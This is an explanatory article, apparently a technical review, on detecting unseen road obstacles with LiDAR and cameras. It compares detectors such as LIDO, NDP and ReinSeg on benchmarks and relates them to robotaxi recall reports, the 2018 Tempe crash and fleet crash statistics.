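$$s = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(1 - \max_c \cos(f, P_c)\right) H + \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\|f'\|^2}{r}\right)\right]$$

Here $f$ and $f'$ are the point's features in the first and second branch, $P_c$ is the prototype of class $c$, $H$ is the entropy scaled between 0 and 1, and $r$ is 5. LIDO also rescales the first part so that its maximum is 1, but the following example omits this step.

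Suppose a point on a car has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the car prototype, an entropy of 0.1 and a squared length of 6. Its score is almost 0. A point on a crate might have a highest similarity of 0.6, an entropy of 0.7 and a squared length of 2, which gives a score of (0.28 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.44. If the network confidently labelled the crate as a vehicle, the entropy would bring the first term close to 0, but the second term could still flag the crate.

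LIDO reached an AuPRC of 14.99 on the STU test set, almost three times the ensemble's score, and cut FPR95 from 58.05% to 34.29%. On the validation set, its two branches together scored 27.53, compared with 14.82 for the first alone and 16.67 for the second alone. The second branch alone had an FPR95 of 100%. LIDO takes 90 milliseconds per STU scan, compared with 2.6 seconds for an ensemble that runs its networks one after another.

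### Inserting objects into other LiDAR datasets

STU uses only one type of LiDAR sensor, so Mosco and colleagues also built test sets from nuScenes, SemanticPOSS and SemanticKITTI, three driving datasets recorded with different LiDAR sensors. They inserted 29 types of object, including bathtubs, pianos and tents, from ModelNet, a collection of 3D models. Their software places an object on the ground and projects it, together with the real scan, onto a grid with one row per laser beam. It keeps only the nearest point in each cell, which removes the back of the object and anything hidden behind it. It then estimates how strongly each surface would reflect the laser from its material, angle and distance.

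In one version of each test set, about 40% of the scans contain a single object on the road. In the other, about 60% contain one to four objects, which may also be on surfaces such as sidewalks. The table compares LIDO with an ensemble of Mask4Former-3D networks. The mIoU columns compare LIDO with a standard network on the known classes, using the single-object version.

| Base dataset | Beams | AuPRC, single object: LIDO / ensemble | AuPRC, one to four objects: LIDO / ensemble | mIoU: standard / LIDO |
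|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticPOSS | 40 | 3.97 / 0.82 | 5.92 / 1.21 | 57.07 / 55.63 |
| SemanticKITTI | 64 | 10.60 / 6.20 | 9.42 / 12.04 | 64.99 / 61.34 |
| nuScenes | 32 | 6.79 / 18.34 | 10.53 / 23.87 | 72.75 / 60.61 |

The ensemble has a clear lead on nuScenes, but much of it comes from the backbone network. When the ensemble used LIDO's backbone, its single-object score fell from 18.34 to 8.26.

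LIDO's loss of accuracy on known classes in nuScenes is more worrying. The IoU fell from 40.2 to 5.1 for bicycles and from 81.8 to 51.1 for motorcycles. For a vehicle, detecting more debris would not make up for mislabeling most bicycles. Mosco and colleagues attribute the drops to the sparse scans and the rarity of these classes, which make it hard to build good prototypes.

The inserted objects only approximate real ones. *DriveOSS* notes that synthetic insertion cannot fully reproduce the sensor's noise or how real materials reflect laser pulses.

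### Training on bumps in the road

Outlier exposure works well for camera detectors, but pasting objects into a LiDAR scan requires corrections for point density and hidden surfaces. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids these corrections by making synthetic objects from road points. The method selects a patch of road points, pulls the far ones towards the sensor to make the patch compact, and raises the points by 25 to 75 cm. The detector, REL, has one set of outputs for the known classes and an equal number for unknowns. Its anomaly score is the logarithm of the ratio of the total evidence for the unknown outputs to the total evidence for the known ones.

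The same group's next detector, NDP, comes from *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It makes more varied bumps:

1. The software picks a road patch with a radius of 0.75 to 1.5 metres and covers it with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that computer graphics uses for natural-looking surfaces.
2. It raises the 30% of points with the highest noise values by up to 40 cm.
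3. It labels the largest connected group of raised points as unknown.

NDP also multiplies each point's anomaly score by a learned weight, which depends on how the network's outputs compare with typical patterns for the known classes. The weight is meant to correct for large differences in how often classes occur. In SemanticKITTI, vegetation makes up more than a quarter of the points, while people and bicycles make up well below 1%.

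The table shows results on the STU test set, including the share of objects found under the benchmark's 50% overlap rule. The last column is calculated from the published object scores.

| Detector | AuPRC | FPR95 | Objects found | False alarms per object found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 0.81 | 100% | 24.0% | 57 |
| Max logit | 0.95 | 81.49% | 26.1% | 89 |
| Deep ensemble | 5.17 | 58.05% | 16.8% | 12 |
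| REL | 10.17 | 21.69% | 34.0% | 13 |
| LIDO | 14.99 | 34.29% | – | – |
| NDP | 61.31 | 3.30% | 25.6% | 1.5 |

NDP's AuPRC is four times LIDO's, but NDP finds no more objects than max logit. Its strength is mainly in avoiding false alarms. NDP's outlines are often inexact, so the overlap requirement probably excludes some partial detections. On the validation set, NDP found 50.5% of the objects, about twice its share on the test set. Max logit and the ensemble each found similar shares on both sets, so NDP's settings probably suit the validation scenes better than the test scenes.

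The bumps seem to matter more than the learned weight. On the validation set, AuPRC was 2.09 for a version trained only on void points, 58.69 for one with the bumps but without the learned weight, and 74.24 for the full detector. Void points helped only when training treated them as uncertain examples. When training treated them as definite unknowns alongside the bumps, AuPRC was 11.03.

Training on raised road points teaches a detector to flag things that stick out of the road and match no known class. Nearly all the STU objects are of this kind, so the score is better evidence of obstacle detection than of a general ability to recognise novelty, though NDP also flags some rubbish bins beside the road.

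Average panoptic quality on known classes barely changed, at 52.37 compared with 52.73 for the standard network. However, the score for road fell from 71.46 to 40.37, offset mainly by a rise for terrain from 30.79 to 65.09. These figures come from a single sequence and may not be typical, but a loss of accuracy on the road would still matter for path planning.

### Why were the early scores so low?

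Sparse points make detection harder. LIDO's validation AuPRC is 40.77 for points within 10 metres and 44.07 between 10 and 20 metres, but it falls to 5.51 between 20 and 30 metres and 0.02 between 40 and 50. The benchmark does not measure detection beyond 50 metres. With a one-second reaction time and the same braking as before, a car travelling faster than about 73 km/h could not stop within that distance.

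AuPRC also falls when unseen objects make up a smaller share of the data. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have 23% precision on RoadObstacle21 but only 4% on the STU validation set.

However, neither can be the main reason for the ensemble's score of 5, because NDP reached 61 on the same scans with the same type of network. The early detectors evidently failed to use information already in the points, which fits with the network's confident mistakes. The results in *DriveOSS* suggest the same. Its test scans have an average of 308 points on unseen objects, about seven times as many as STU's validation scans. Yet LIDO's AuPRC on DriveOSS is only 4.44, and the best detector tested, RbA on Mask4Former-3D, has 12.57 with an FPR95 of 100%. The evaluation did not include NDP.

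Differences between sensors and streets also affect the results. A standard network trained on SemanticKITTI, which was recorded with a 64-beam sensor, reached an mIoU of about 65 on that dataset's validation scans but only 36.75 on ordinary STU scans. When Zhang and colleagues adapted LIDO to STU using scans from two sequences without unseen objects, its FPR95 fell from 34.85% to 12.87%. The adaptation also used artificial outliers, so familiarity with the sensor may not explain the whole improvement.

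### Scoring cameras and LiDAR on the same points

LiDAR scores on STU are not directly comparable to camera scores on RoadObstacle21. The two benchmarks differ in how rare unseen objects are and in which classes count as known. RoadObstacle21 scores only the road, while STU also counts false alarms on buildings, trees and everything else around the car.

*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* provides a closer comparison by running camera detectors on front-camera images and scoring them on the LiDAR points within that camera's view. The table lists these scores alongside LiDAR results from the full validation set.

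| Detector | Sensor | AuPRC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Front camera | 37.12 | 75.21% |
| UNO | Front camera | 37.10 | 62.29% |
| Mask2Anomaly | Front camera | 36.38 | 78.09% |
| DenseHybrid | Front camera | 26.63 | 76.36% |
| RbA | LiDAR | 1.64 | 100% |
| Deep ensemble | LiDAR | 6.94 | 37.34% |
| LIDO | LiDAR | 27.53 | 34.86% |
| NDP | LiDAR | 74.24 | 1.43% |

In 2025, cameras were far ahead of LiDAR in AuPRC. With the same anomaly score, RbA's AuPRC was more than twenty times higher on images than on LiDAR. By 2026, NDP had overtaken all the camera detectors on both measures.

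The comparison is still unfair to the cameras in some ways. Cityscapes has no known class for parking lots or the backs of traffic signs, but STU treats them as ordinary, so a camera detector is penalized for flagging them. LiDAR points near the edge of an image may not line up with the right pixels. NDP was also trained on a sequence from STU's own car, and the camera detectors were not. On the other hand, the cameras had to cover only the front view. NDP's lead is large enough that LiDAR is probably better at finding nearby objects on these roads, but a fair test would train both kinds of detector on the same streets.

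### Clustering, occupancy and open-set segmentation

If LiDAR's advantage is that it measures shape, a simpler approach would be to remove the ground from the scan, as CODA did, and treat every remaining cluster of points on the road as an obstacle. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* tried removing the ground with a program called Patchwork++. It worked well at short range, but at longer distances and on uneven roads it often left ground points in the scan or removed objects along with the ground. Its settings were also hard to adapt to different terrain. Low objects, such as a board lying flat, are the most likely to be removed because they have almost no height to measure.

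Occupancy methods divide space into small cubes, called voxels, and predict which ones are filled. A vehicle could avoid a filled voxel without identifying what is in it. Some of these methods also mark voxels that seem anomalous. One is OccOoD, which uses several cameras, according to Zhang and colleagues. Neither STU nor DriveOSS scores voxels, so there are no occupancy results to compare with those above. An occupancy task is planned for DriveOSS.

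Open-set segmentation keeps the class list and adds an "unknown" label. Li and colleagues describe three LiDAR methods that do this. REAL adds outputs and trains them on objects made by resizing parts of the point cloud. APF uses adversarial training to represent unknowns in feature space. LiON inserts shapes from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models, and learns when to leave a point unlabelled.

On two leftover classes in SemanticKITTI, "other structure" and "other object", their AuPRC is 20.08, 36.10 and 44.68 respectively. Max logit with the newer Mask4Former network reaches 53.86 on the same test, compared with 0.95 on STU. The leftover classes have little variety and appear in the training scans as ignored points, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a method can detect road debris.

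*DriveOSS* also tests how well a network can label points as either a known class or unknown. It labels points as unknown using a threshold that catches 95% of the points on unseen objects in the validation set. LIDO did best at this threshold, but its IoU for unseen objects was only 1.07%. Its mIoU for known classes fell from 40.99% to 22.98% because it relabelled many ordinary points as unknown.

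### Combining cameras with LiDAR

So far, combining LiDAR and cameras has produced less encouraging results than one would expect from sensors with different weaknesses. A camera can show a flat board that barely changes the shape of the road, while LiDAR can measure a grey box that blends in with the asphalt.

*DriveOSS* compared two LiDAR networks with versions that also use six cameras. Adding cameras to Mask4Former-3D raised mIoU on ordinary scenes from 34.98 to 48.44, but lowered AuPRC on unseen objects with all five anomaly scores, for example from 12.57 to 5.79 with RbA. Adding cameras to the other network, LCPS, raised AuPRC with all five scores, but never above 1.75.

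Zhang and colleagues had more success with ReinSeg, which adds images from STU's eight cameras to an adapted version of LIDO. ReinSeg divides the ground into cells 25 cm wide, and each cell that contains LiDAR points takes information from the parts of the images that seem most relevant. This information can change a point's feature vector by at most 10% of its length. Removing this limit reduced AuPRC from 35.67 to 18.43.

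ReinSeg's validation AuPRC of 35.67 is about 8 points above the original LIDO's 27.54, but the images account for only part of that:

| Version | AuPRC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIDO | 27.54 | 34.85% |
| LIDO adapted to STU | 30.02 | 12.87% |
| Same, with the added layers but no images | 32.99 | 11.58% |
| ReinSeg, with images | 35.67 | 10.61% |

The images add 2.7 points once the extra layers are in place, and they seem to help mostly by showing what kind of street the car is on. When Zhang and colleagues substituted images from elsewhere on the same drive, at least 25 metres away, AuPRC fell only to 34.96. ReinSeg reduces each image to a grid of 8 by 14 patches, and a small crate would fill only a tiny part of one patch.

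At 95% recall, ReinSeg wrongly flags about 10,500 ordinary points per scan while correctly flagging about 42 points on unseen objects. Its published comparison omits NDP, which uses only LiDAR and reached more than twice ReinSeg's AuPRC on the same validation set. Adding images to NDP would better test whether cameras help when the LiDAR detector is already strong.

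## What do benchmark scores say about a vehicle in traffic?

Detecting an object is only the first step towards avoiding it. The driving software then has to track the object from frame to frame, predict where it will go, judge whether hitting it would matter, and decide whether to brake, steer or carry on. The benchmarks described so far score only detection, but a mistake in any later step can make the vehicle respond wrongly to an object it detected correctly.

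### From detection to braking

US recall reports describe failures at most of these steps. Manufacturers write the reports and file them with NHTSA, often with little information about causes.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported a tracking failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). In rare cases, a stopped car could drive off while no longer detecting a person lying right beside it.

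In December 2023, a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, made contact with a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. The truck was a familiar kind of object moving in an unfamiliar way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* describes the defect as an incorrect prediction of another vehicle's motion.

In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*. The Robot Report says Waymo's fix corrected an error that gave the pole a "low damage score". The software had presumably detected the pole, since it had scored it, but underestimated the damage a collision would cause.

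A vehicle can avoid an object that its network did not recognise. If the network confidently labels a sofa as a car, the vehicle will probably still brake, because it would brake for a stationary car too. It could also brake in response to LiDAR points on the sofa, without any label. The wrong label becomes dangerous if the software predicts that the "car" will drive away.

In June 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as a possible failure to detect and respond to heavy smoke. The car still braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, and nobody was hurt. The report does not explain what triggered the braking. This is one of the cases here closest to a failure caused by novelty, since Zoox found no similar event in its records.

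### False alarms per hour

Maximized Entropy was the best detector in the 2021 obstacle results of Chan and colleagues. At their most lenient overlap threshold, 0.25, it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles and made 151 false detections in 327 images, or 0.46 per image. A camera that delivers ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so the same rate on the road would give

$$\frac{151}{327} \times 36{,}000 \approx 16{,}600$$

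false detections an hour before any filtering.

Shoeb and colleagues publish no such counts for newer detectors, but the best mean F1 in their obstacle ranking, 78.4, allows a rough estimate. If the detector with that score missed as many obstacles as it falsely reported, it would have made about 84 errors of each kind. That is 0.26 false detections per image, or about 9,200 an hour. Detectors have improved since 2021, but by much less than a vehicle needs.

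Precision is even lower in ordinary driving than these counts suggest, because almost no frames contain an obstacle, whereas every image in the obstacle track does. The table applies the 2021 detector's error rates to an hour of driving. It assumes that corner cases are as frequent as in the ONCE recordings, about one scene in a thousand, and that each affected frame contains one obstacle.

| | Benchmark | One hour of driving |
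|---|---|---|
| Frames | 327 | 36,000 |
| Obstacles | 388 | 36 |
| Obstacles found | 252 | 23 |
| False detections | 151 | 16,600 |
| Share of detections that are correct | 63% | 0.14% |

The same detector goes from being right nearly two times in three to being right about once in 700.

The hourly figure is probably too high for an ordinary street, because the benchmark deliberately includes cracked roads and sun glare on wet asphalt. It also includes many repeats of the same mistake. If each mistake lasted one second, the 16,600 false detections would come from about 1,660 separate causes, which is still about one every two seconds. Requiring an object to persist over several frames removes flicker but not cracks in the road, which also persist. A LiDAR check could filter out many of the cracks, since they have no height, but it might also filter out a flat board.

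If a company accepts one needless emergency stop per 1,000 hours, the later stages would have to reject all but one in about 17 million of these false detections while keeping the detections of real obstacles. No pixel or component score measures whether they can do both.

Needless braking has injured people. In *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), NHTSA concluded that hard braking by Zoox's software had contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and three caused injuries. Zoox acknowledged that its software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision". Nothing suggests that unseen objects triggered the braking, but a false alarm about debris could have the same result.

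### The 2018 crash in Tempe

The best-documented failure after a successful detection happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
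|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in time for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and travelling at 72 km/h. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², with a limit on how quickly the braking could increase. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop.

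The software's classification errors led to its prediction errors. Whenever it changed the pedestrian's label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

Planning failed next. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of worries about false alarms. By the end of the delay, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, and in such cases the system was designed to slow the car only gradually. The human operator, whose job was to take over, had been looking down until about a second before impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

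Uber's software had classes for both pedestrians and bicyclists, so novelty in the benchmarks' sense did not cause the crash. But the software labeled unknown objects "other", which is the kind of output a detector of unseen objects is supposed to give. It gave these objects no direction of travel and treated them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. If a perfect anomaly detector had reported "unknown object" to the same planner, the planner would have treated the object as stationary. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if braking can only make a collision less severe.

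### Gates, floodwater and construction zones

Waymo's 2025 recall over gates and chains is the official case that most resembles a road-obstacle benchmark. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused injuries. It attributes them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded, so it is unclear whether perception or planning failed. The report also does not describe what Waymo's networks had trained on, so it is unclear whether novelty contributed. During its investigation, NHTSA noted that several incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". A thin chain may still be hard for a sensor to detect, even if a person would notice it.

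The flood recall of 2026 is easier to classify because the response failed after a correct detection. On April 20, an empty Waymo car detected potentially impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping. Waymo's first remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood, but it did not improve detection or the response.

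In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes 13 construction-zone failures from that spring. In six of them, in Phoenix, its cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. In the other seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software had wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the zone, or both. Cones and signs are common objects, but a car can detect every cone without recognising that together they close a lane.

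Waymo updated the software in June, but in November three of its cars entered an active construction closure and another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other came after a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

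Other recent cases also have little to do with objects missing from a class list:

- Waymo cars stopped for school buses but drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). This was a planning failure. Most of the known violations came after Waymo's software fix, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports, though Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026.
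- NHTSA is investigating Avride, another robotaxi developer, partly over how its cars respond to stationary objects that partly block a lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059*, the defect is inaccurate sideways manoeuvres made "with high confidence", which points to planning.
- In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA recorded minor injuries. The child belonged to a known class, and the likely difficulty was that the SUV hid the child until late.
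- NHTSA is examining nine crashes, one of them fatal, to find out whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software detects and responds to poor visibility. This is a question of domain shift.

Many of these cases fit the distinction Huang and colleagues' survey draws between anomalies and things that are normal but critical to the driving task, such as a traffic light or a police officer's gesture. A stopped school bus belongs in the second group. Better scores on RoadAnomaly21 would probably not prevent such failures.

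However, recalls are a poor sample for judging how often unusual objects cause trouble, because they cover only problems that a regulator or manufacturer considered serious enough to act on. Unusual objects are more prominent in crash reports. In its February slides, NHTSA (2026) lists 144 frontal impacts by vehicles equipped for automated driving, 77% of them with stationary or other objects. The automated driving system was engaged in 127 of the 144. Contributing factors include fallen debris, chains and cables, gate arms and animals.

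### Testing the whole driving system

A benchmark can include the later steps by scoring the path a car would take. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* dataset (2025) does this with 4,021 recorded driving segments, chosen to show situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. A model receives camera images, the car's recent motion and a route instruction, and outputs a planned path. Human raters have already scored several possible paths for the same moment, and the model does well if its path is close to one they rated highly.

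A model can score well on this test without labelling the sofa in its lane, as long as its planned path avoids the sofa. This is closer to what a passenger needs than a pixel score. But the test is *open-loop*: the recording does not change in response to the model's plan. The model is therefore never tested on what would happen after its planned path took the car too close to an obstacle.

In the Tempe crash, 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software planned to pass to the right of the pedestrian. The plan was valid at that moment but became impossible 0.3 seconds later because she had kept walking. An open-loop test that scored only the first moment might have accepted the plan.

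In a *closed-loop* test, a simulator moves the car according to the driving system's decisions and generates new sensor data from the new position, so errors can build up as they would on a road. The result depends on how realistic the simulator is, including how the other vehicles behave. Strange objects caused traffic jams in AnoVox, for example, and a closed-loop test in a similar jam would mostly measure how the driving system handles queueing.

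### Unknown hazards in ISO 21448

The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle is broken, for example because a sensor or an algorithm is not good enough for the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A flooded road that the developers have tested is a known scenario, while an object or situation that nobody on the team has thought of and that would cause a crash is an unknown hazardous one.

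Developers cannot test an unknown scenario directly, so under the standard they search for such scenarios, for instance through long test drives and varied simulation. Once a hazard is known, they can improve the system or restrict where it operates, as Waymo did after the flood. They continue until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, which does not require showing that the system recognises every possible object.

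Benchmarks can contribute to this search, but they are too small to show that little remains to be found. Suppose a detector found every one of the 31 object types in RoadObstacle21, and suppose those types were a random sample of everything that might lie on a road. If the detector misses a share $q$ of all types, the chance that none of those types appears in the sample is $(1-q)^{31}$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that the perfect result would leave plausible:

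$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/31} \approx 9\%$$

The detector could still miss one object type in eleven. Even this limit is too generous to the detector, because people chose objects that were practical to place on a road rather than sampling types at random.

Chan and colleagues warn that people may mistake their benchmark for a safety guarantee, and that it "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment". One reason they give is that the datasets are far too small to represent every possible anomaly.

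### What fleet records add

The main counterargument is that robotaxis already drive millions of miles among real debris, animals and roadworks, and that their crash records measure what matters. These records cover the whole system, including maps, multiple sensors and remote staff. A weak anomaly detector may do little harm if the other parts compensate for it.

Waymo claims 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The company produced those numbers itself. A more independent analysis of federal data, in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although the number of accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars.

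These figures are good evidence about ordinary driving but much weaker evidence about unseen objects, because crashes with debris are rare for human drivers too. The AAA Foundation estimates that there were 319,724 debris crashes in six years. At roughly 3.2 trillion miles of US driving a year, that is one police-reported debris crash per 60 million miles. NHTSA reports that Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. Human drivers would average fewer than two debris crashes over that distance, and about one time in five they would have none.

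A fleet would need to drive about 180 million miles without a debris crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below one per 60 million miles. Waymo was adding about two million miles a week in 2025. At that pace it would have reached 180 million in spring 2026, so its record is now long enough for a first comparison. Someone would have to sort Waymo's crashes by the object involved and count only those serious enough that a human driver would have reported them to the police.

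The comparison would also need to cover the same kinds of roads. Waymo began freeway service only in 2025 and has suspended it twice since, so most of its miles come from slower streets, where a car has more time to react to a crate. Restricting a fleet to conditions it handles well is a legitimate way to keep people safe, but the crash record then provides little evidence about the excluded conditions.
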